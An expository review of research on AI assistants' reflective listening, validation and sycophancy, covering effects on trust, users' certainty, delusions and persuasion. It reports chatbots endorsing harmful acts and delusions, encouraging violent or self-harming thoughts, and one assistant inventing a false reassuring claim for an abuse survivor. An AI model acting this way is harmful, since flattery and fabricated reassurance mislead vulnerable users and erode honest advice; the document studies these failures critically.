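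AI assistants don't always follow written principles. Zhang and colleagues found that their chatbot interviewer asked several questions at once in 28.7% of the turns in which it asked any, although its prompt told it to ask one at a time. They suggest checking each reply against the rule before the bot speaks, although this would lengthen the pauses. A rule against endorsing users' opinions would be harder to check, because a program can count questions more easily than it can determine whether "That makes sense" refers to a feeling or a claim.

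*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a fix in which a program scores how strongly the user's latest message resembles delusional language, and the assistant's prompt includes the score. The experiment compares replies from GPT-5 and two smaller models with and without the score. GPT-5 also writes the users' messages, which are one to three sentences long and imitate the style of real Reddit users. Simulation avoids exposing vulnerable people to bad replies, but a lower score would show only that the simulated users' language had changed. A real person might stop mentioning a belief because the assistant had become less receptive, while still holding it.

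Giving a model more time to reason has made little difference so far. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behavior was 2.6 percentage points lower with high reasoning effort, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Delusional behavior here includes claiming to be conscious as well as endorsing delusions. Qwen models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

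Improvements may also weaken over a long conversation. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the test conversations, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behavior by about 4 points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way, but had no clear effect on the group of behaviors that includes summaries and affirmation. Late in a long conversation, a model might therefore sound about as reflective as it did at the start but be somewhat more likely to go along with a delusion.

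## Whether reflection and validation raise trust in an assistant

Assistants often reflect and validate when people bring them personal problems, but few experiments have directly tested whether this makes users trust them more. Researchers have more often asked whether an assistant seems warm or empathic, or whether it makes people feel heard. These ratings are only indirect evidence about trust, because a user could rate an assistant highly on all of them and still doubt what it tells her about a drug.

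### Five levels of validation

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau asked about trust. Participants read about a conflict at work or in private life, then read an AI assistant's reply to the person who had described it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies to fit five levels of validation.

| Level | Tone | Treatment of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions or criticizes it |
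| Neutral | Objective, impersonal | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Polite, mildly warm | Supports it to a limited extent |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, with praise | Takes the user's side |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, deferential | Fully endorses and glorifies it |

After the researchers removed careless answers, 501 people had read about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work. They rated the assistant on seven-point scales for trust (whether it seemed trustworthy, honest and reliable), competence and warmth. They also rated how far they agreed with six statements, which make up the Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale. In summary, the statements are that the assistant:

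- was just telling me what I wanted to hear
- gave a response that matched my point of view
- seemed to side with me only to please me
- gave praise that felt exaggerated or put on
- would have agreed with me even if I had clearly been in the wrong
- validated my perspective too much

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so Yu and Rau averaged the six into a single score. The score rose from the critical replies to the hyper-sycophantic ones, with an especially large jump between the affirmative and sycophantic replies. Readers could evidently tell mild support from flattery. But the scale measures readers' impressions, and an assistant that agrees with a user who is right will score higher on the second statement. The fifth statement comes closest to the meaning of sycophancy because it concerns how the assistant would have treated a user who was wrong, though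 readers could only guess at that.

Trust and ratings of competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. The drop was most visible for conflicts at work and disputes about tasks, and somewhat less so for some conflicts about personal relationships. Ratings of warmth usually peaked with the affirmative replies too, but in personal relationship conflicts they rose again for the most extravagant flattery.

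Trust peaked at either the neutral or the affirmative reply, which counts against the simple idea that more validation always produces more trust. The result is weaker evidence on whether mild validation helps. Moving from a critical reply to a neutral one only removes criticism. The step from neutral to affirmative does add mild validation, but affirmative replies did not clearly earn more trust than neutral ones.

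The drop at the top of the scale may also be larger than it would be in ordinary use. Participants read scenarios and imagined being the user instead of chatting with the assistant themselves, and flattery is easier to notice when it is aimed at someone else. The published statistics also imply that each person rated ten replies, presumably covering all five levels. A gushing reply looks worse beside a measured one, but most users see only their own assistant's replies. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophantic advice, participants trusted the agreeing assistant more.

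Yu and Rau also collected replies from ten current models to 20 real conflicts and had the models score them on the same six statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest, all above 4.3 out of 7. Replies to personal conflicts scored higher than replies to conflicts at work. If the models' scores are reliable, assistants validate more in personal conflicts, where readers seem to mind it less than in work conflicts.

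### A counselor in virtual reality

Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, tested wording closer to a counselor's reflections, and did so in live conversation. Twenty people put on virtual-reality headsets and sat across a table from an animated counselor, who asked moderately personal questions and followed up on the answers. GPT-4o mini wrote the counselor's words. Each participant had four short conversations, one for each combination of two features:

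- **Wording.** In the reflective version, the prompt told the model to reflect the answer briefly, recognize the feeling or value behind it, validate it, and reassure the participant where appropriate. In the neutral version, the counselor acknowledged the answer and asked the next question.
- **Movement.** The counselor either copied the participant's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching a few seconds later, or didn't.

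Participants then rated the counselor's empathy using 12 traits, such as "supportive" and "caring", and gave their general impression. The table shows the average totals.

| Rating | Neutral wording, no copying | Neutral wording, copying | Reflective wording, no copying | Reflective wording, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 42.0 | 46.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| General positivity | 34.3 | 38.1 | 39.4 | 40.1 |

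Reflective wording raised empathy by about seven points on average (p = .013) but did not significantly raise general positivity (p = .078). Copying the participant's movements did not significantly raise either, although Bailenson and Yee's character got better ratings when it copied head movements. With only 20 participants, Gomez and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

The study may not have fully tested the reflective wording either. Participants rated how attuned the counselor's language was on a scale from 3 to 21. The reflective version averaged 12.0 and the neutral version 10.2, so many participants noticed little difference. The counselor also sometimes started talking while a participant was still thinking, which would make any listener less effective.

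Some participants noticed the reflections and liked them. One wrote that the counselor "used specific words I used" and that this made them feel seen. This is similar to the finding that restaurant customers tipped more when the waitress repeated their orders. Another participant thought the counselor seemed more involved because it rephrased each answer before asking the next question. After a neutral conversation, a participant complained that the counselor seemed to be collecting information for its own benefit.

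Gomez and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they trusted the counselor. The counselor mostly asked questions, so it gave participants little advice to trust or doubt. The experiment shows that combining reflection, validation and reassurance can make a machine seem more empathic, but this affects trust only if people are more likely to believe machines that seem empathic.

### Whether empathy leads to trust

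Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested this with 115 people, whose average age was about 21. Participants talked with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For about half of them, prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the others, prompts set its cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the person's feelings). After every two exchanges, participants were asked "To what extent do you trust this AI?" and answered on a seven-point scale.

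| What the prompt increased | Change in trust, minimal to medium | Change in trust, minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | No significant effect |

How competent the chatbot seemed to participants mattered nearly four times as much as its warmth, which suggests that friendliness can't make up for answers that seem poor. But the prompt described competence partly as confidence, and the ratings don't show whether participants could tell a correct answer from a confident mistake.

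Warmth had a smaller effect, and part of it may have come from the prompt, which listed trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm person. Participants also rated the warmer chatbot about 0.4 points more competent, although its instructions on competence were the same. Their liking for the chatbot may have influenced this rating, or the instruction to be kind may have made its answers more helpful.

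Cognitive empathy resembles reflection, because a counselor reflects partly to show that she has understood. But these results don't establish that reflection raises trust while emotional sympathy doesn't, because participants did not perceive the two kinds of empathy as the prompts intended. Moving from the minimal to the maximal cognitive prompt raised their ratings of how well the chatbot could take their perspective by 0.31 points, while the same change in the affective prompt raised them by 0.46. The cognitive prompt had much larger effects on how competent and how useful the chatbot seemed (0.80 and 0.87). People may therefore have had a good reason to trust it more, namely that it answered their questions better. A chatbot could also follow the cognitive prompt without paraphrasing anything.

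There is some evidence that users can feel closer to a chatbot without trusting it more. Participants found the chatbot more humanlike, and generally felt closer to it, when they discussed relationships or lifestyle rather than biology or history, but they did not trust it significantly more.

### The same advice after different "thinking"

In Kadambi's experiment, the quality of the answers could change along with the tone. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using the same prompt to generate everyone's advice. They asked 234 people to describe a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. GPT-4o answered each message with a short suggestion, such as breaking a large job into smaller steps.

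Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they answer, and the researchers varied only this display. One group saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot said it aimed to be supportive and validating. A second group saw a panel in which it said it would rely on expert, evidence-based guidance. The third group saw no panel.

| Rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
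|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the supportive panel made the chatbot seem warmer and more emotionally responsive but did not significantly raise its score for understanding and trust. The expert panel did raise that score. This is troubling because the instructions for writing the advice were identical, so the chatbot's claim to expertise was empty. People apparently gave it more credit for saying it would consult good evidence.

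It is less certain how much of this credit was trust. Only one of the four statements used for the score was about trust ("I trusted the chatbot"), while the others were about whether it understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups. The people who saw no panel also didn't have the five-second wait, and several participants took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. Some of the difference may therefore have come from how much effort the chatbot seemed to make.

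The supportive panel also included a promise of validation, but the advice that followed contained none. One participant liked the suggestion but was disappointed because the thinking had led them to expect something more empathetic and personal. Others called the display patronizing or fake, while one said they were willing to accept the suggestion "based on the empathy expressed". These are only comments, but they suggest that an average rating can hide opposite reactions to the same sympathetic phrase.

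### What regular users say about their trust

Brief experiments can't show how trust develops over months of use. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who already used AI for emotional support at least once a week. They kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews, and 22 of them shared a total of 75 chat transcripts.

The assistants in the transcripts used many of the same techniques as counselors. They reflected feelings back to 14 participants, with openings such as "It sounds like you're going through...", told 15 that their feelings were normal or understandable, and complimented or encouraged 16. They asked a personal question within their first three messages in 42 of the 75 conversations. The models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study may therefore have asked few questions mainly because they had only one reply to write.

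Participants said it was crucial to their trust that the assistant understood their situation accurately. Accurate reflections could contribute to that trust, but participants gave other reasons for it too. Eleven had checked what the assistant told them against sources or their own knowledge, and one noticed that its answer was close to what a doctor had said.

Seventeen participants described learning to shape the assistant's replies, which is a more doubtful reason to trust it. One trusted the assistant "a bit more because I've told the AI how to respond to me". Another felt unseen, rewrote the prompt, and reported in the next diary entry that the new version made them feel validated. Adjusting a prompt until the answers feel right can make them more relevant or merely more agreeable, and the user may not know which. Volpato and colleagues warn that customizing an assistant may create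 a sense of familiarity that people mistake for well-founded trust.

Most participants described themselves as cautious. Twenty-one stressed they controlled the conversation, and many said they judged the answers for themselves. Half worried about sycophancy, addiction or isolation. But 11 also described habitual use or emotional closeness, and one of these described chatting without much thought, as "an emotional dump". Another said the AI did not really understand them, but also that it had come to seem like a friend, perhaps even a best friend. How much people say they trust an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

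In one transcript, a participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative who knew their address, and was afraid of being found. To reassure them, the assistant claimed to have seen many people in the same situation, none of whom had been found or harassed. It had no such experience, and anyone who believed the claim might take fewer precautions. The assistant could have simply reflected the participant's fear without inventing a fact.

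Because the study recruited frequent users, it probably missed people who had tried an assistant, found its sympathy hollow and stopped using it. It also can't separate the effect of the reflective phrases from the effects of the advice, constant availability and privacy that participants valued.

### Feeling heard by a machine

In studies of whether AI can make people feel heard, people respond better to replies AI wrote but worse to replies they believe AI wrote. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, calls these seemingly conflicting findings "dueling effects".

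Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who participants believed wrote it. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or an AI, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions.

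The two effects roughly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that participants in this experiment felt equally heard by people and by AI when responses were accurately labeled as human or AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of the label more fully. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

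The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because most people doubt that a machine can mean "I feel your pain", but a user can check whether a reflection such as "You're afraid of letting your sister down" is right. Users who know a machine wrote the reply may therefore discount reflections less than expressions of sympathy.

People can rate AI replies higher than human ones even when they know the source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, used only truthful labels and let participants choose who would respond. In the first three of their four studies, people chose a human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. In the second study, the AI's lead on feeling heard was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, where the human replies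 came from crisis responders and other people whose replies had been rated highly empathic, the lead was only 0.21 points. The size of the lead evidently depends a good deal on who writes the human replies.

Wenger and colleagues also measured feeling heard by asking whether a reply made people feel comforted, cared for and validated. People can feel all three even when the responder hasn't understood them, so these ratings may partly measure how soothing a reply was. They don't measure whether people would believe the responder's next factual claim.

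A label can change how much people trust a text without any change in the text's accuracy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people who thought a human had written the advice rated it as more empathic and more reliable than people who thought AI had. The effects were small, at 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, and the label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a similar effect among 4,976 people in the US and the UK, who rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate whether the headlines were true or false.

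Distrust of machines gives users limited protection against being swayed by an assistant's sympathetic manner. Someone using ChatGPT knows throughout that she is talking to a machine, so her distrust applies to its plain replies as well as its reflective ones. It may lower her trust overall, but she may still trust a reflective reply more than a plain one.

### Single moves and bundles

To test whether a feature of a reply raises trust, researchers need to compare replies that differ only in that feature. They have come close to doing this for labels and claims of expertise, but not for reflection or validation.

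| Feature | What varied with it | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Nothing else | Lowered the perceived reliability of medical advice and accuracy of headlines |
| Claim of expertise | A five-second wait, when compared with no thinking | Raised a combined score for understanding and trust |
| Copied movements | Nothing else, though several movements together | Not measured |
| Reflection | Validation, reassurance and other supportive wording | Not measured |
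| Validation | Tone, praise and agreement | No clear gain over neutral replies; a loss when it became flattery |
| Warmth | Potentially the content of the answers | Small rise |
| Cognitive empathy | The apparent competence and usefulness of the answers | Small rise |

None of these experiments compared how much people trusted an assistant when it gave the same advice with and without a simple reflection. This matters because different parts of a reply could affect trust in opposite directions. If an accurate paraphrase raised trust and the compliment after it lowered trust by the same amount, a study of the whole reply would find no effect. A developer who then removed the compliments would increase trust in the assistant without making it more accurate.

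## Whether validation makes users surer of their own views

Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel usually already has an opinion about who was right. If the assistant sides with her, she may become more convinced of it, whatever she thinks of the assistant. Most experiments on this have tested the effect of endorsing the user's view, not of validating her feelings alone. Their results depend heavily on what the comparison group heard.

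### Approval in personal quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models approved about 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the forum had blamed, the models approved in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they approved in 47% of cases. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people, must also mean percentage points, because the forum's approval rate for the blamed writers was zero.

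These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For the harmful statements, the typical model clearly approved or disapproved in only 1,432 of the 6,560 cases. Stanford University (2026) reported that the models endorsed the harmful behavior 47% of the time, but they clearly approved of it in only about a tenth of all replies. Still, a reply that helps someone forge a signature without comment is not reassuring, and Cheng and colleagues note that silence can also work as approval.

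Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed in one of four quarrels, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to approve or disapprove. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

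| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, label varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
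| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. After disapproval, 75% of the letters apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval.

The tone of the reply made no detectable difference to these judgments. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. Approval made people surer they were right in either tone, so the effect apparently came from the approval rather than the friendliness. Tone affected only trust in the adviser's integrity, which approval seems to have raised by about half a point less when the reply was warm. That result was barely significant, but it would make sense if warm approval looked like flattery.

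Approval made people surer of themselves even when they were told that an AI had written the reply. In the second experiment, everyone read AI-written replies, but half believed that a person had written theirs. Although that half trusted the adviser more, approval affected both groups' certainty about equally. The effect was larger among people who considered the adviser objective. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view of the quarrel. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person involved or that person's point of view.

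### What approval was compared with

None of the three experiments had a group that received no reply, so the table can't show whether approval made people surer or disapproval made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply, but found that readers often took such replies as approval.

The averages given here are rough reconstructions from the published percentages. After approval, people rated themselves between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 for being in the right in all three experiments. After disapproval, they averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 for the imagined quarrels but 4.2 for their own. The effect was smaller in the live chats mainly because people discussing their own conduct were less swayed by the chatbot's criticism, since it is easier to accept that a character you are playing behaved badly than that you did.

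Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether chatbots do harm depends on what would have happened without them. A user might otherwise have complained to a loyal friend and heard much the same verdict, or asked a blunt sister and apologized that evening. The choice of conflicts also matters. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for fairly minor, ambiguous ones, partly so that participants' opinions would have room to change. People may be harder to sway about more serious conflicts, such as a divorce.

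The missing neutral group also helps explain why participants trusted approval here, while readers in Yu and Rau's five-level study lost trust when validation became lavish. Approval raised trust even in the two experiments in which people only read a reply about an imagined quarrel, so neither personal involvement nor live conversation can be the main reason for the difference.

The two studies may not conflict. Yu and Rau's readers also trusted mildly supportive replies more than critical ones, a comparison close to the one Cheng and colleagues made. Cheng and colleagues set their live chatbot to approve about as often as commercial assistants do, which is much less conspicuous than the praise that lowered readers' trust in Yu and Rau's assistant. Cheng and colleagues' participants also each saw only one kind of reply, so none could compare approval with a more measured answer.

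### A default chatbot and a more sycophantic one

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, mostly with real money at stake. The decisions included how much to give a stranger, how much to invest in a stock fund, and what someone's tax bill would be. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. One group then decided without talking to a chatbot, while the others first chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot had ordinary instructions, and the other was also told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

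The default chatbot was already one-sided, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The figure was 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

Two conversations illustrate the difference between the default chatbot and the more sycophantic one. In one of the tasks, three strangers each had $3 and could put some of it into a shared fund, which grew by a fifth before they split it equally. Two participants were leaning toward contributing little. The default chatbot told one of them that his instinct was generous but that he was weighing it against uncertainty, which is a complex reflection. It also explained correctly that he would lose 60 cents of every dollar he put in, but that the group as a whole would gain. He contributed $1.61. The other participant contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot said that past experience was a valuable guide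 and that trusting those instincts could help.

The average effects across all the tasks were smaller. The table shows each chatbot's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The first two rows show the effect on the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| Outcome | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between their final decisions | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
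| Gap in their confidence in each direction | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final decision, matters of preference | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Certainty about the final decision, questions with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Size of errors, questions with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The default chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although it mostly gave them arguments for what they already favored. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

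The default chatbot made people slightly less confident in their initial leaning, and the more sycophantic one made them more confident. The drop (−0.07) is doubtful because it was significant only before Conlon and Schwardmann adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The rise, and the difference between the two chatbots, were significant with or without that adjustment. So a chatbot that favors the user's side doesn't necessarily make her surer of her opinion, but one instructed to build her confidence can do so in three minutes.

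On questions with a right answer, both chatbots made people surer, but only the default one clearly made them more accurate. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot gained at least as much certainty, but their accuracy improved much less. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.09), so the pattern is only weak evidence that some of the added confidence came from encouragement rather than information.

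Conlon and Schwardmann also examined which features of a sycophantic conversation best predicted its effect on decisions. The share of arguments on the user's side was the best predictor, and flattery was the worst. This fits Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which found no effect of tone. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's finding is only a correlation, and praise and one-sided arguments tended to occur together.

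Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one, by only 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Even when discussing their own decisions in live chats, they didn't want extra encouragement. Commercial models may already flatter users about as much as users like. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Most were somewhat less one-sided than the experiment's default chatbot, and one-sidedness showed no upward trend after 2024.

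It is less clear how far the reassuring result extends. A person deciding how much to invest has little pride at stake and may welcome a fact she hadn't considered. The default chatbot's effect on decisions involving moral or social tradeoffs was only −0.07 and not significant, though it also didn't differ significantly from the effect on the other tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm in politics and personal conflict, where the user's identity is involved.

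### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four divisive topics and four language models. Chatbots set up to be sycophantic made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize the results as showing that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while more explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable versions sometimes shifted them. They similarly found that a default model did little to entrench people's views and a deliberately agreeable one did more.

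Talking to a sycophantic chatbot also made people rate themselves more favorably compared with others, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed these chatbots because the chatbots validated them. They warned that people's preference for sycophantic AI and their "blindness" to its sycophancy could create echo chambers. Validation may therefore matter more because it brings people back to a chatbot that agrees with them than because of its effect on an opinion in one conversation.

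Most people also discuss politics with other people, and a chatbot's influence might not last after they argue with one of them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that consistently reinforced their views, consistently opposed them, or gave both sides. Each participant then discussed the issue with another person by text.

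People who had prepared with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others did, but they tended to trust it less. A developer who relied on users' ratings would probably drop the chatbot that had done most to make people reconsider. Changing one's mind isn't always an improvement, though, and the opposing chatbot would have argued just as hard against a correct opinion.

People who had prepared with the reinforcing chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partners. This is a counterexample to the idea that validation always makes people harder to deal with, although being polite in a discussion is easier than apologizing to someone you have wronged. The experiment averaged fewer than 30 people per group and could reliably detect only large effects, so it can't rule out that reinforcement hardened opinions somewhat.

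### How a careful user can still go wrong

Even a user who isn't gullible can become too sure of her own views when talking to an assistant. Suppose she thinks her theory has an even chance of being right, and believes the assistant agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement is three times as likely if she is right, so when the assistant agrees, her odds should rise from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If she rephrases the theory twice and treats each new agreement as independent evidence, her odds reach 27 to 1, or 96%.

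Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumptions about how often the assistant agrees may be wrong. If it would have agreed 90% of the time whether or not she was right, the three agreements gave her no evidence and her confidence should still be 50%. If she had guessed that it agrees 80% of the time when she is wrong, the same three agreements would have raised her confidence only to 59%. Whether users become more confident than they should therefore depends largely on whether they know how readily their assistant agrees.

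Conlon and Schwardmann explain their main result by suggesting that users who expect chatbots to take their side can discount the agreement and still learn from the facts. Consistent with this, the default chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite leanings by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among people who used it less often. Regular users may differ in other ways too, so experience with chatbots isn't the only possible reason. Discounting would fail when a chatbot is more agreeable than the user expects, as the more sycophantic one presumably was.

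United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally into "delusional spiraling". She offers a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and she returns with a bolder version, which it also affirms. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

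An assistant can also mislead someone while saying only true things. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried only sequences that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was any three rising numbers, so those sequences fitted it too and could not show them that their guess was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit of testing only examples that fit one's guess.

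A user who suspects that her manager wants her out can run into the same problem. If she asks for other signs of it, an assistant may list canceled meetings, short emails and work going to colleagues. These happen to people whose managers want them gone, but also to people with busy managers. Once she finds two of them in her week, she will probably be surer of her theory, although she has learned almost nothing about whether it is true.

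### Delusions

Delusions are the extreme case of unwarranted certainty. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines them as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Moore and colleagues analyzed the largest collection of relevant conversations, which consists of logs from 19 users. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

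Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (more than 80% in one passage). Their category covers six behaviors, including affirming the user, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas and explaining away evidence against those ideas. One of the most common was summarizing what the user had said, which a good counselor also does. A chatbot that summarized a delusion accurately and then disputed it would still have added to the total, so the figure doesn't mean that the chatbots agreed with delusions that often.

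The chatbots acknowledged users' feelings more often than they discouraged harm. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots soon acknowledged the feelings behind them in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged the thoughts in 33.3%. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

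These logs can't show how common such cases are. Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. A rate would require knowing how many people use chatbots just as heavily and come to no harm. Moore and colleagues also mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but that count doesn't give a rate among chatbot users either.

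The logs also can't prove that chatbots caused the delusions. Some people develop delusions every year for reasons unrelated to AI, and ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them developed a delusion in a given year for unrelated reasons, that would be 100,000 people, and many would talk to the chatbot about it. Their logs would contain many delusions and frequent agreement from the chatbot even if that agreement had no effect on their beliefs.

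One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Because the fiction writing came first, the belief is hard to explain as a delusion the user already had. This is only weak evidence, though, because Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses and little information beyond the messages, so we don't know what else was happening in the person's life.

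Causation could run in either direction for some of the patterns in the logs. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The chatbot's declarations of love may have kept people talking, or people who were already infatuated may have talked longer and prompted more declarations. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Jared Moore's suitably cautious statement that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

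Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that endorses delusions. But AI companies could release a less agreeable model to a random half of their users first and compare how often signs of delusion appear in the two groups. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. These cases would help show how people who develop delusions differ from those who don't.

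## Whether a good listener persuades more and gets bad advice followed

If a user wants to stop taking her blood pressure pills and an assistant advises against it, a counselor would expect her to be more receptive to the advice once she feels heard. Reflective listening might therefore make an assistant more persuasive, whether its advice is good or bad. Santoro and colleagues found no such benefit among human canvassers, whose stories persuaded people just as well without good listening. Experiments with chatbots have compared listening with other methods of persuasion, and some have also checked whether people act on the advice.

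### Listening compared with supplying facts

The largest comparison comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model for up to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The model argued for an assigned position, and the researchers randomly gave it one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. With the other prompts, the model had to:

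- supply facts and evidence
- tell stories
- point out that other people agree
- appeal to the participant's moral values
- use techniques from parliamentary debates
- choose freely among all the methods
- use deep canvassing, which meant drawing out the participant's views and listening to them before giving any arguments

Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The basic prompt, which gave no advice on method, moved them by 8.34. Deep canvassing, in which the model listened first, was significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

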